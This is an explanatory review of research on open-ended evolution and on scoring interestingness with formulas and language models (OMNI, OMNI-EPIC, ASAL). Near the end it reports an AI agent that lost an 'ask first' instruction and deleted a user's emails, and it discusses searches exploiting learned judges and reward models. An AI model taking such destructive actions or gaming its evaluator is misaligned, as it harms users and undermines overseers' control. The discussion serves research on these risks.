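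Their other test used Avida, a world of self-copying programs. In one environment, programs could gain an advantage only by copying themselves efficiently. Complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off, apparently because shorter working code copies faster. In the other, programs also earned extra computing time for solving logic problems from the designers' list, and complexity was still rising at the end. In this test, complexity grew for longer when programs were also rewarded for set tasks than when they were left to reproduce. That growth may eventually stop, because the list of problems is finite. Novelty declined slowly in Avida overall.

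Lisa Soros also used an early version of the measures to test Chromaria, the world of coloured creatures. She removed three of the proposed conditions for open-ended evolution, including the minimal criterion, and found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria depended on all of them. The result may not hold in other worlds.

The complexity measure records only the complexity of the most complex survivor. A passive trend would also raise this maximum, so a rise doesn't show that anything favoured complexity.

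### Novelty at three levels

All these measures depend on a list of components that someone drew up beforehand. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) make that dependence part of the definition. They distinguish a model, which describes a particular system, from a meta-model, which supplies the kinds of concept used to build models. *Variation* is novelty within the model, *innovation* changes the model, and *emergence* changes the meta-model.

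Suppose a biologist keeps a notebook on a pond that has one species of single-celled alga. The notebook has a row for each species and columns for the number of cells and their average size.

| Event in the pond | What happens to the notebook | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Average cell size rises from 10 to 12 micrometres | She writes a new number in an existing box | Variation |
| A second species of single-celled alga evolves | She adds a row under the same headings | Innovation |
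| Cells of one species begin to live and reproduce as many-celled bodies | She needs a new kind of entry, for things made of cells | Emergence |

Emergence happens only once for each new kind of entry. When a second type of many-celled body evolves, the biologist's notebook already has a place for it, so it is an innovation. How a change is classified also depends on how she set up the notebook. If she had started with a separate page for many-celled bodies, the first one would have been only an innovation. If she had listed the second species in advance with a population of zero, its arrival would have been a variation.

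Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can continually produce innovations or emergent events. Variation alone doesn't count. By this standard, novelty search in a corridor isn't open-ended even while it keeps finding new stopping places, because each one is just another value of a variable the designer chose beforehand. This fits the earlier worry that such a search can't add a measurement to its own behaviour space.

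They also separate two meanings of "end". An open-ended process may be one that doesn't stop, or one that has no specific objective. A roll of dice has no objective but is soon over, while a system in a repeating cycle keeps running but has reached its end state. They think open-endedness most likely needs both, but their formal definition requires only the continual production of events. A system that pursued a fixed goal could therefore satisfy it, as long as it kept creating new kinds of thing.

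No physical system can satisfy this requirement forever, because each new level needs many more parts. If it takes 100 entities from one level to make one at the next, an entity five levels up contains 100⁵, or ten billion, of the smallest parts, and each further level multiplies that by 100. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical open-endedness from effective open-endedness, which requires only enough such events for the purpose at hand. They say that even for life on Earth, one can claim open-endedness only so far.

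### Whether a system can outgrow its measures

Stepney and Hickinbotham, in *What is a Parasite?*, start from the premise that an open-ended system eventually moves outside any model people build of it. They later argued that every measure depends on a model of what there is to count, so such a system eventually outgrows any measure too. They concluded that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point, and that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms behind it.

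Stepney and Hickinbotham's evidence came from eight long runs of Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are small programs. Parasites appeared, and other molecules evolved ways of resisting them. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report that the study began with measures that suit any system, then added measures designed for the innovations that had appeared. Stepney and Hickinbotham reject the idea that one measure, fixed before the run, could be enough.

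Hughes and colleagues disagree, arguing that quantifying open-endedness is possible and important. Their definition uses an outside observer's prediction errors, so it doesn't require a list of kinds. If each artifact were a photograph of the pond, the first many-celled bodies could surprise an observer who had no concept of a body. If each artifact were only a count of cells and their average size, the observer might not notice the bodies. A fixed measure can therefore still work when new kinds of thing appear, provided the record is detailed enough to show them, but someone has to choose what to record.

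Bedau and colleagues acknowledged a form of this problem in 1998 but doubted that it was severe. They expected major innovations to show up indirectly at several levels. For instance, a count of cell types would show a burst of activity when multicellular life began, even though it has no category for bodies. This is plausible for large changes, but an innovation that rearranged existing cell types without adding any would not change the count.

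Designing a measure after the run makes novelty too easy to find, because a researcher who searches a long record for something new and then builds a measure to fit it will nearly always succeed. Hughes and colleagues avoid this by requiring the observer to choose a loss function without knowledge of the system, though their rule may miss real novelty. Stepney and Hickinbotham design measures after the run and so risk finding novelty everywhere. Testing such a measure on fresh runs would reduce that risk, but a truly open-ended system might do something different each time.

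*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (Lorantos and Spector, 2025) uses Lenia, a family of simulations in which lifelike patterns grow and move on a grid. Lorantos and Spector rank patterns against one another for stability, distinctiveness and distance from crowded regions, so that, in their view, nothing pushes the system towards a final goal. Across 50 runs of each method, theirs produced 0.91% more variety and 1.06% less complexity than selecting for stability alone. They take the lower complexity as a sign that the system avoided trivial complication, but they could as easily have counted higher complexity as a success, so the measurement was not much of a test. They also compared individual patterns, and because patterns from the same run aren't independent, this makes small differences look more statistically secure than they are.

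### Evolution with the fitness function removed

Sharma built Genesis, the software world without a fitness function, to find out what an artificial system needs when nobody scores its organisms. Genesis has resource limits, competition between organisms and an archive of old types. It also has a controller that adjusts how strict the constraints are to keep between 70% and 90% of the population viable.

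Sharma uses separate tests for activity and open-endedness. A run is active if, by the median reading, at least a tenth of changes to genomes last more than 500 generations. It is open-ended only if the complexity of the organisms keeps rising. The main experiment had 12 runs, each with 512 organisms and lasting 10,000 generations. Seven stayed active, significantly more than with novelty search or three other methods, though with so few runs the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. In those seven runs, the complexity of the organisms plateaued between 140 and 155 on Sharma's scale.

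Removing either the controller or the archive made over 90% of runs fail, so activity depended on two devices that the designer had added. The controller steers the population towards a stated range, which is a destination for the population even though no organism has one. Natural evolution has no such controller. Genesis therefore shows that a system can work without a fitness score, but doesn't show that it can work without steering.

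Sharma next let organisms alter their surroundings by releasing a long-lasting chemical. The chemical built up in ten runs, while in ten sham runs the organisms bore the penalty for releasing it but none accumulated. After 50,000 generations, the organisms' behaviour was equally complex in both groups. Sharma concludes that changing the environment isn't enough unless success also depends on how common each type is. The experiment didn't test that condition, which recalls the lizards and the cross-feeding bacteria. The organisms' form also had zero complexity in both groups, so the result is weak evidence about worlds in which organisms already have some complexity to build on.

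A later version protects new species from competition while they develop. Its real and sham runs began to differ in genome size and number of species, but so far Sharma has reported only two short trials. Sharma suspects that fixed physical laws may be limiting complexity, and is preparing an experiment with 100 worlds whose laws can evolve. Worlds will reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain, which gives them a fitness function, though the organisms in them will still have none.

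## Interestingness as a score, judged by formulas and by AI models

Scoring interestingness, the quality of being worth further exploration, is more ambitious than scoring worlds for their complexity. A program that could measure interestingness could search for whatever scores highest, which would make open-endedness an ordinary objective. Whether this can work depends on what interestingness is and on whether a measure of it stays accurate once a search starts to maximise it.

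### Judgement, compression progress and sophistication

Stanley and Lehman leave it to informed people to judge what is interesting. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they argue that people can often sense that something is worth pursuing before anyone knows where it will lead. Picbreeder depended on this kind of judgement, because its visitors kept whatever interested them. With this approach, there is no formula for a program to exploit. But a person can't look at all of the millions of artifacts a program can produce, and it remains unclear what to do when two informed people disagree.

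Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, proposed a formula instead. He treats an observer as a program that compresses what it has seen, and defines interestingness as compression progress:

$$I = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Here h is everything the observer has seen so far, including the latest artifact, and C is the number of bits the observer needs to store h. The first term uses the predictor the observer had before learning from that artifact, and the second uses the improved one. Both terms use the same data, so the score rewards the observer only for what it has learned, not for being shown something simpler.

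Suppose the observer sees 100 digits, each 0 or 1. If the observer gave a digit probability p before seeing it, storing that digit takes log₂(1/p) bits.

| Sequence | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 in turn, a rule the observer already knows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses of a fair coin | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Each digit repeats the last one 90% of the time, but the observer at first expects 70% | 64 | 47 | 17 |

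The regular sequence and the coin tosses both score zero, because the observer already knows the regular sequence's pattern and the coin tosses have no pattern to learn. The third sequence scores 17 because the observer had only half learned its pattern. Once the observer expects 90%, another 100 digits of the same kind score zero too. Like sparseness, compression progress depends on what came before, so it is a selection criterion but not an objective function.

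The formula gives the random walk a score of zero, although the walk met both of the conditions set by Hughes and colleagues. An observer who knows how the marker moves needs 1 bit to store each step, and watching longer doesn't reduce that. The drifting walk scores above zero at first, but its score shrinks towards zero as the observer learns the drift.

A score that rewards learning can still reward endless trivia. An unlimited supply of bent coins, each with its own bias, would stay interesting forever if the observer had to learn each coin separately. If a coin lands the same way 90% of the time and the observer starts by expecting 50%, learning the bias saves about 53 bits on 100 tosses. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, make the same criticism of training methods that favour whatever an agent is currently getting better at. Such an agent could rearrange silverware indefinitely,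 because each slightly new pattern requires real learning.

Another candidate, sophistication, measures how much structure an artifact contains. It is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the artifact is a typical member, with no further pattern to single it out. The invented figures below show how sophistication differs from the length of a complete description.

| Picture of 1,000 black or white pixels | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the picture | Total |
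|---|---|---|---|
| All white | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Static | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Map of a coastline | 300 | 200 | 500 |

The static has the longest complete description, but it is a generic member of the set "all pictures of this size", which has a very short description. The map isn't generic in that set, because its patterns allow a description much shorter than 1,000 bits. Describing a set in which it is generic means describing what coastlines look like, so the map has a sophistication of 300, compared with 20 for each of the others. Lorantos and Spector instead measured complexity in Lenia by the size of the compressed file, which corresponds to the right-hand column and is largest for static.

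Unlike compression progress, sophistication depends only on the artifact, which makes it an objective function. A second copy of the map scores as much as the first, so a search for high sophistication alone could keep producing the same map. Also, no general method can find the shortest program that describes something. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) object that such measures either can't be computed or fail to capture what people mean by complexity.

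### Asking a language model which tasks are interesting

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses a language model to judge how interesting tasks are and choose which ones an agent should practise. People often write about what interests or bores them, and Zhang and colleagues reason that a model trained on that writing has learned what people find interesting.

The program tests the agent on its tasks at intervals and estimates learning progress, the recent change in its success rate on each one. A falling rate counts as well as a rising one, so that the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting. The program gives tasks with more progress a higher chance of selection. It then gives the language model a list of what the agent already does well and has it judge which other tasks are interesting. The program multiplies the chances of the boring ones by 0.001,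 so the agent practises an interesting task about 1,000 times as often as a boring one with equal progress.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that only changed a number in a task, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. They ran each method 10 times, and the table gives the median results.

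| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 14 | 82 | 78% |

The agent guided by the language model also learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. An agent that can make a pickaxe has already learned most of what it needs to collect seven pieces of wood. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the same three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

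Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an oracle that always gave the intended answer, and the results hardly changed. This shows that the model's judgments of what was boring matched the experimenters'. In Crafter, though, a boring task was just "the same task with a different number", which a one-line rule could have detected. A better argument for the model is that it also worked when the boring tasks combined two interesting ones or reworded the same task ("gather wood" for "collect wood"), whereas a hand-written rule would have needed changing each time.

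In a third test, GPT-4 had no list of tasks to choose from. It proposed tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when the program added random tasks and favoured those with learning progress, and none when it picked tasks at random. But the random tasks could require up to ten successive states of the kitchen, and most were too hard to learn, whereas GPT-4's proposals included picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine. The comparison shows that GPT-4 could propose feasible tasks, but provides much less evidence about whether it could recognise interesting ones.

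The designers' instructions to the model describe the ultimate goal as learning "as many interestingly different skills as possible". This gives the agent a purpose but doesn't specify a skill that would complete it.

### Letting the model write the worlds

Kitchens and grid worlds run out of things to do. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the program code for each new task, including its surroundings, its reward and the conditions under which it ends. An archive stores the tasks that agents have learned and those they have failed. Each round goes as follows:

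1. The program picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it.
2. A language model reads these and proposes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
3. A language model turns the proposal into code.
4. A second check compares the result with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
5. An agent that has mastered a similar task trains on the new one, and further code tests whether it succeeds.
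6. If the agent fails, the model may revise the task, for example by removing obstacles. After a set number of attempts, the program records the task as a failure.

In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the program then proposed a bridge with both. The agent that had mastered the moving segments was trained further and learned to cross the combined bridge too. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the program proposed later platform tasks that involved no pushing.

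Training takes a long time, so Faldor and colleagues also ran the program for 200 rounds without it, assuming that agents could solve every task. The three starting tasks contained no moving objects, but the program later generated moving platforms, levers, buttons and ball games with moving targets.

To see what the judgement of interestingness contributed, they removed it from both the proposals and the later check. They placed all the tasks on a map by how similar their descriptions and code were, and counted how many squares of the map each version reached. The full system reached more squares than the version without the judgement or a version without the archive. However, they ran each version only three times, so even a result in which all three runs of one version beat all three of another would happen by chance one time in 20.

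Their other measure counts tasks that are suitably difficult, that agents eventually solve, and that a language model rates as interesting given the tasks already solved. Over five runs of each version, the full system scored highest and its count kept rising, which Faldor and colleagues call a new high-water mark for the field. But this measure favours the full system by design, because the system uses a language model's ratings of interestingness to select its tasks and the measure uses such ratings to count them. The count of squares is fairer in this respect. The runs were also short. In the one described in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected 1.

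### Scoring a whole run

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC evaluate one task at a time, while ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), by Kumar and colleagues, evaluates an entire simulation. ASAL starts with a family of simulations whose rules or starting states can vary. A search program tries different settings, and a vision model evaluates the images that each simulation produces.

A vision model such as CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, and images with similar content get similar lists. CLIP learned this from pictures paired with text, so Kumar and colleagues treat its representation as a stand-in for a human observer's. Two screens of static differ in about half their pixels, but such a model will probably give them similar representations. Measuring the distance between representations should therefore make it harder to score well by producing noise.

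To score a simulation, the program compares each image with the most similar earlier image from the same run, and then averages these similarities:

$$\text{score}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T'<T}\ \langle z_T, z_{T'}\rangle\Big]$$

Here θ is the simulation's settings, z_T is the representation of its image at time T, and the angle brackets denote similarity. A low score means the simulation keeps producing images unlike its earlier ones, so the search looks for the lowest score. The numbers below are invented and cover four images from each of three simulations.

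| Simulation | Second image | Third image | Fourth image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes at once | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Switches between two patterns | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Keeps changing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

This applies novelty search's idea of distance from the nearest neighbour to the successive moments of one run. Kumar and colleagues report that it found cellular automata that are open-ended like Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours.

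ASAL can also search for a simulation that matches a written description, which gives the search a destination. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents ASAL++, a successor that runs such searches in a series. A second model, Gemma-3, proposes a target, ASAL searches for a simulation that fits it, and Gemma-3 then proposes the next target. The series needs no destination even though each search has one. Similarly, POET's agents had a clear objective on each obstacle course, but there was no final course.

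### Maximising each step and selecting a process

Hughes and colleagues leave open whether anyone can "directly optimize for open-endedness". That phrase could mean scoring every artifact and always keeping the highest-scoring one, or comparing whole processes and keeping the one that turns out to be open-ended.

Maximising compression progress at each step can give the opposite result from maximising it over a whole run. Suppose one direction leads to an artifact that gives the observer 10 bits of compression progress, after which nothing new ever appears. Another gives 2 bits, then 3, then 4, then 5, and so on. A program that maximises each step chooses the first direction. A search that compares whole runs chooses the second if the runs last at least four steps, because 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14. If they last only three, the second direction totals 9 bits, and the search wrongly chooses the first.

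The definition by novelty and learnability is better suited to comparing whole runs, because its conditions concern an endless sequence and no single artifact can meet them. Hughes and colleagues contrast it with an earlier proposal by Minqi Jiang and others, in which a program would invent training environments and optimise an explicit score for learning potential, diversity and relevance to the real world. Hughes and colleagues define learnability over the whole series, not for each environment as Jiang's proposal does. They conclude that whether Jiang's system is open-ended depends on how someone builds it. They also mention searching for open-ended systems, which is close to what ASAL does.

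ASAL's score is an objective function, because it evaluates each simulation on its own. But the search has this objective, and the simulation it selects doesn't. A cellular automaton's rules don't refer to novelty or to CLIP. Like the bottle cap, the automaton serves a purpose that it doesn't pursue. So a search can have open-endedness as its objective without making the open-ended process objective-driven.

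The search records each simulation for only a limited time, so it may select one that produces new images until the recording stops and then immediately freezes.

### Whether a model's judgement can be exploited

Zhang and colleagues base their case for language models on the failure of hand-written measures. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. A program rewarded for novelty can produce many artifacts that differ only on the surface, as with the maze that opened onto a plain. They argue that any formula for interestingness will have such gaps, and that human judgement, as language models have absorbed it, has fewer.

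The dispute on this point is smaller than it looks, because OMNI's designers accept that their own remedy is subject to Goodhart's law. In their discussion, they expect any model to show such failures once a search optimises against it. If someone trained a task generator to produce whatever the model rates as interesting, the model's ratings might no longer be a good guide to what is interesting.

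How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on how strongly the search optimizes for its approval. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 1 boring task in 100. If a generator that isn't trained on the judge's approval proposes 50 interesting tasks and 50 boring ones, about one boring task gets through for every two such batches. A generator trained on that approval could learn to propose only the kinds of boring task that the judge wrongly approves. Every approved task would then be boring, even though the judge was no worse than before.

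OMNI and OMNI-EPIC are closer to the first case. Their language models propose or filter tasks, and nobody trains the proposing model to win approval. Their good results therefore don't show that the models' judgement would stay reliable under heavy optimisation. ASAL optimises more strongly, because it searches for simulation settings that improve the score. It could in principle find images whose CLIP representations keep changing but which a person would find monotonous.

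There is evidence from a related problem that learned judges fail in this way. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* cites work by Gao and colleagues (2023) on language models trained to score highly on a reward model, a neural network trained to predict human preferences. As training continued, the scores it gave kept rising while performance by the true standard began to fall. That work concerned the quality of answers, not interestingness, but OMNI's judge is also a learned stand-in for human opinion.

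Zhang and colleagues propose that people rate some of the judge's verdicts and that the designers retrain it on those ratings as often as necessary. This brings back the informed human judgement of Stanley and Lehman, though people would only have to check a sample. The score would also change during the search, so retraining may fix a flaw that the search has learned to exploit.

A judge trained on what people have already written may be worst at recognising something without precedent. Faldor and colleagues admit that OMNI-EPIC may be reproducing environments from its model's training data, though they searched online and couldn't find the same environments. They also suggest that the model might generalise beyond human data when it can consult a growing archive, but they leave this for others to study. They asked 50 people whether agents had succeeded at tasks, and the program's verdicts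 matched theirs 72.7% of the time, but this comparison didn't test judgements of interestingness.

### Doing without a score

The author of *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Ata Zare, draws a more radical conclusion from the same failures. If every measure invites exploitation, a measure of novelty does too. He proposes to drop such metrics altogether, a change that he calls the OMEGA shift, "from Optimization and Maximization to Emergence through Generative Autopoiesis". (Autopoiesis is the ability of a system to maintain and reproduce itself.)

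Zare's design, RECLAIM, is a world of small neural networks that start with 5 to 50 nodes. Each network processes data, and its output becomes part of the other networks' surroundings. Processing uses energy. A network that compresses and predicts its data well gains more energy than it uses, and one whose energy reaches zero disappears. No outside model evaluates the results, and Zare contrasts this with ASAL.

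Zare concedes that the energy rule is "a designed selection criterion", but argues that it measures whether a network can survive, not whether it does what a person wants. The rule does differ from OMNI in this way, because a network passes if it keeps its energy above zero, and nobody compares its output with an idea of interesting output. But calling the rule physics doesn't make it neutral. Zare chose to reward compression and prediction because he hopes they will lead to intelligence, and another designer could have rewarded something else.

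He also claims that the design makes it structurally impossible for networks to game human intentions. This is true in the narrow sense that the rules don't state those intentions, but the networks could still disappoint the designer. If some of the incoming data never changed, a very simple network could predict it perfectly and live on it indefinitely. A designer who found the world full of such networks might change the data or the energy prices. The designer would then again be selecting by a human judgement of what is interesting, this time among worlds. RECLAIM is a theoretical framework without experiments, so nobody knows yet how often this would happen.

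### Steering without a stated goal

An engineer who dislikes what an ordinary program does can change its objective function. Open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to change, Hughes and colleagues note, and they become harder to predict by design. In a field as broad as mathematics, such a system might produce only obscure theorems. They suggest keeping people in the loop, as Picbreeder did, but add that the system would then have to bring unexpected and important artifacts to people's attention. They regard it as an unsolved problem to direct an open-ended system towards an objective without ending its open-endedness. Sheth and colleagues add that finding one artifact acceptable gives little assurance about the more novel ones that will follow, and that guidance that worked early on may stop working as the system changes. They describe an OpenClaw agent that shortened its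 record of a conversation, lost an instruction to ask first as a result, and began deleting the user's emails. Most of their proposals restrict a system without specifying what it should look for. Designers could keep exploration close to behaviour known to be safe, limit how much each artifact may differ from the last, set rules that no artifact may break, and have simple monitors pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. They also suggest building safety requirements into minimal criterion coevolution, so that an artifact that failed them could not reproduce. Sheth and colleagues accept that every such limit rules out some novelty, because they argue that no system can maximise novelty, speed and safety all at once.
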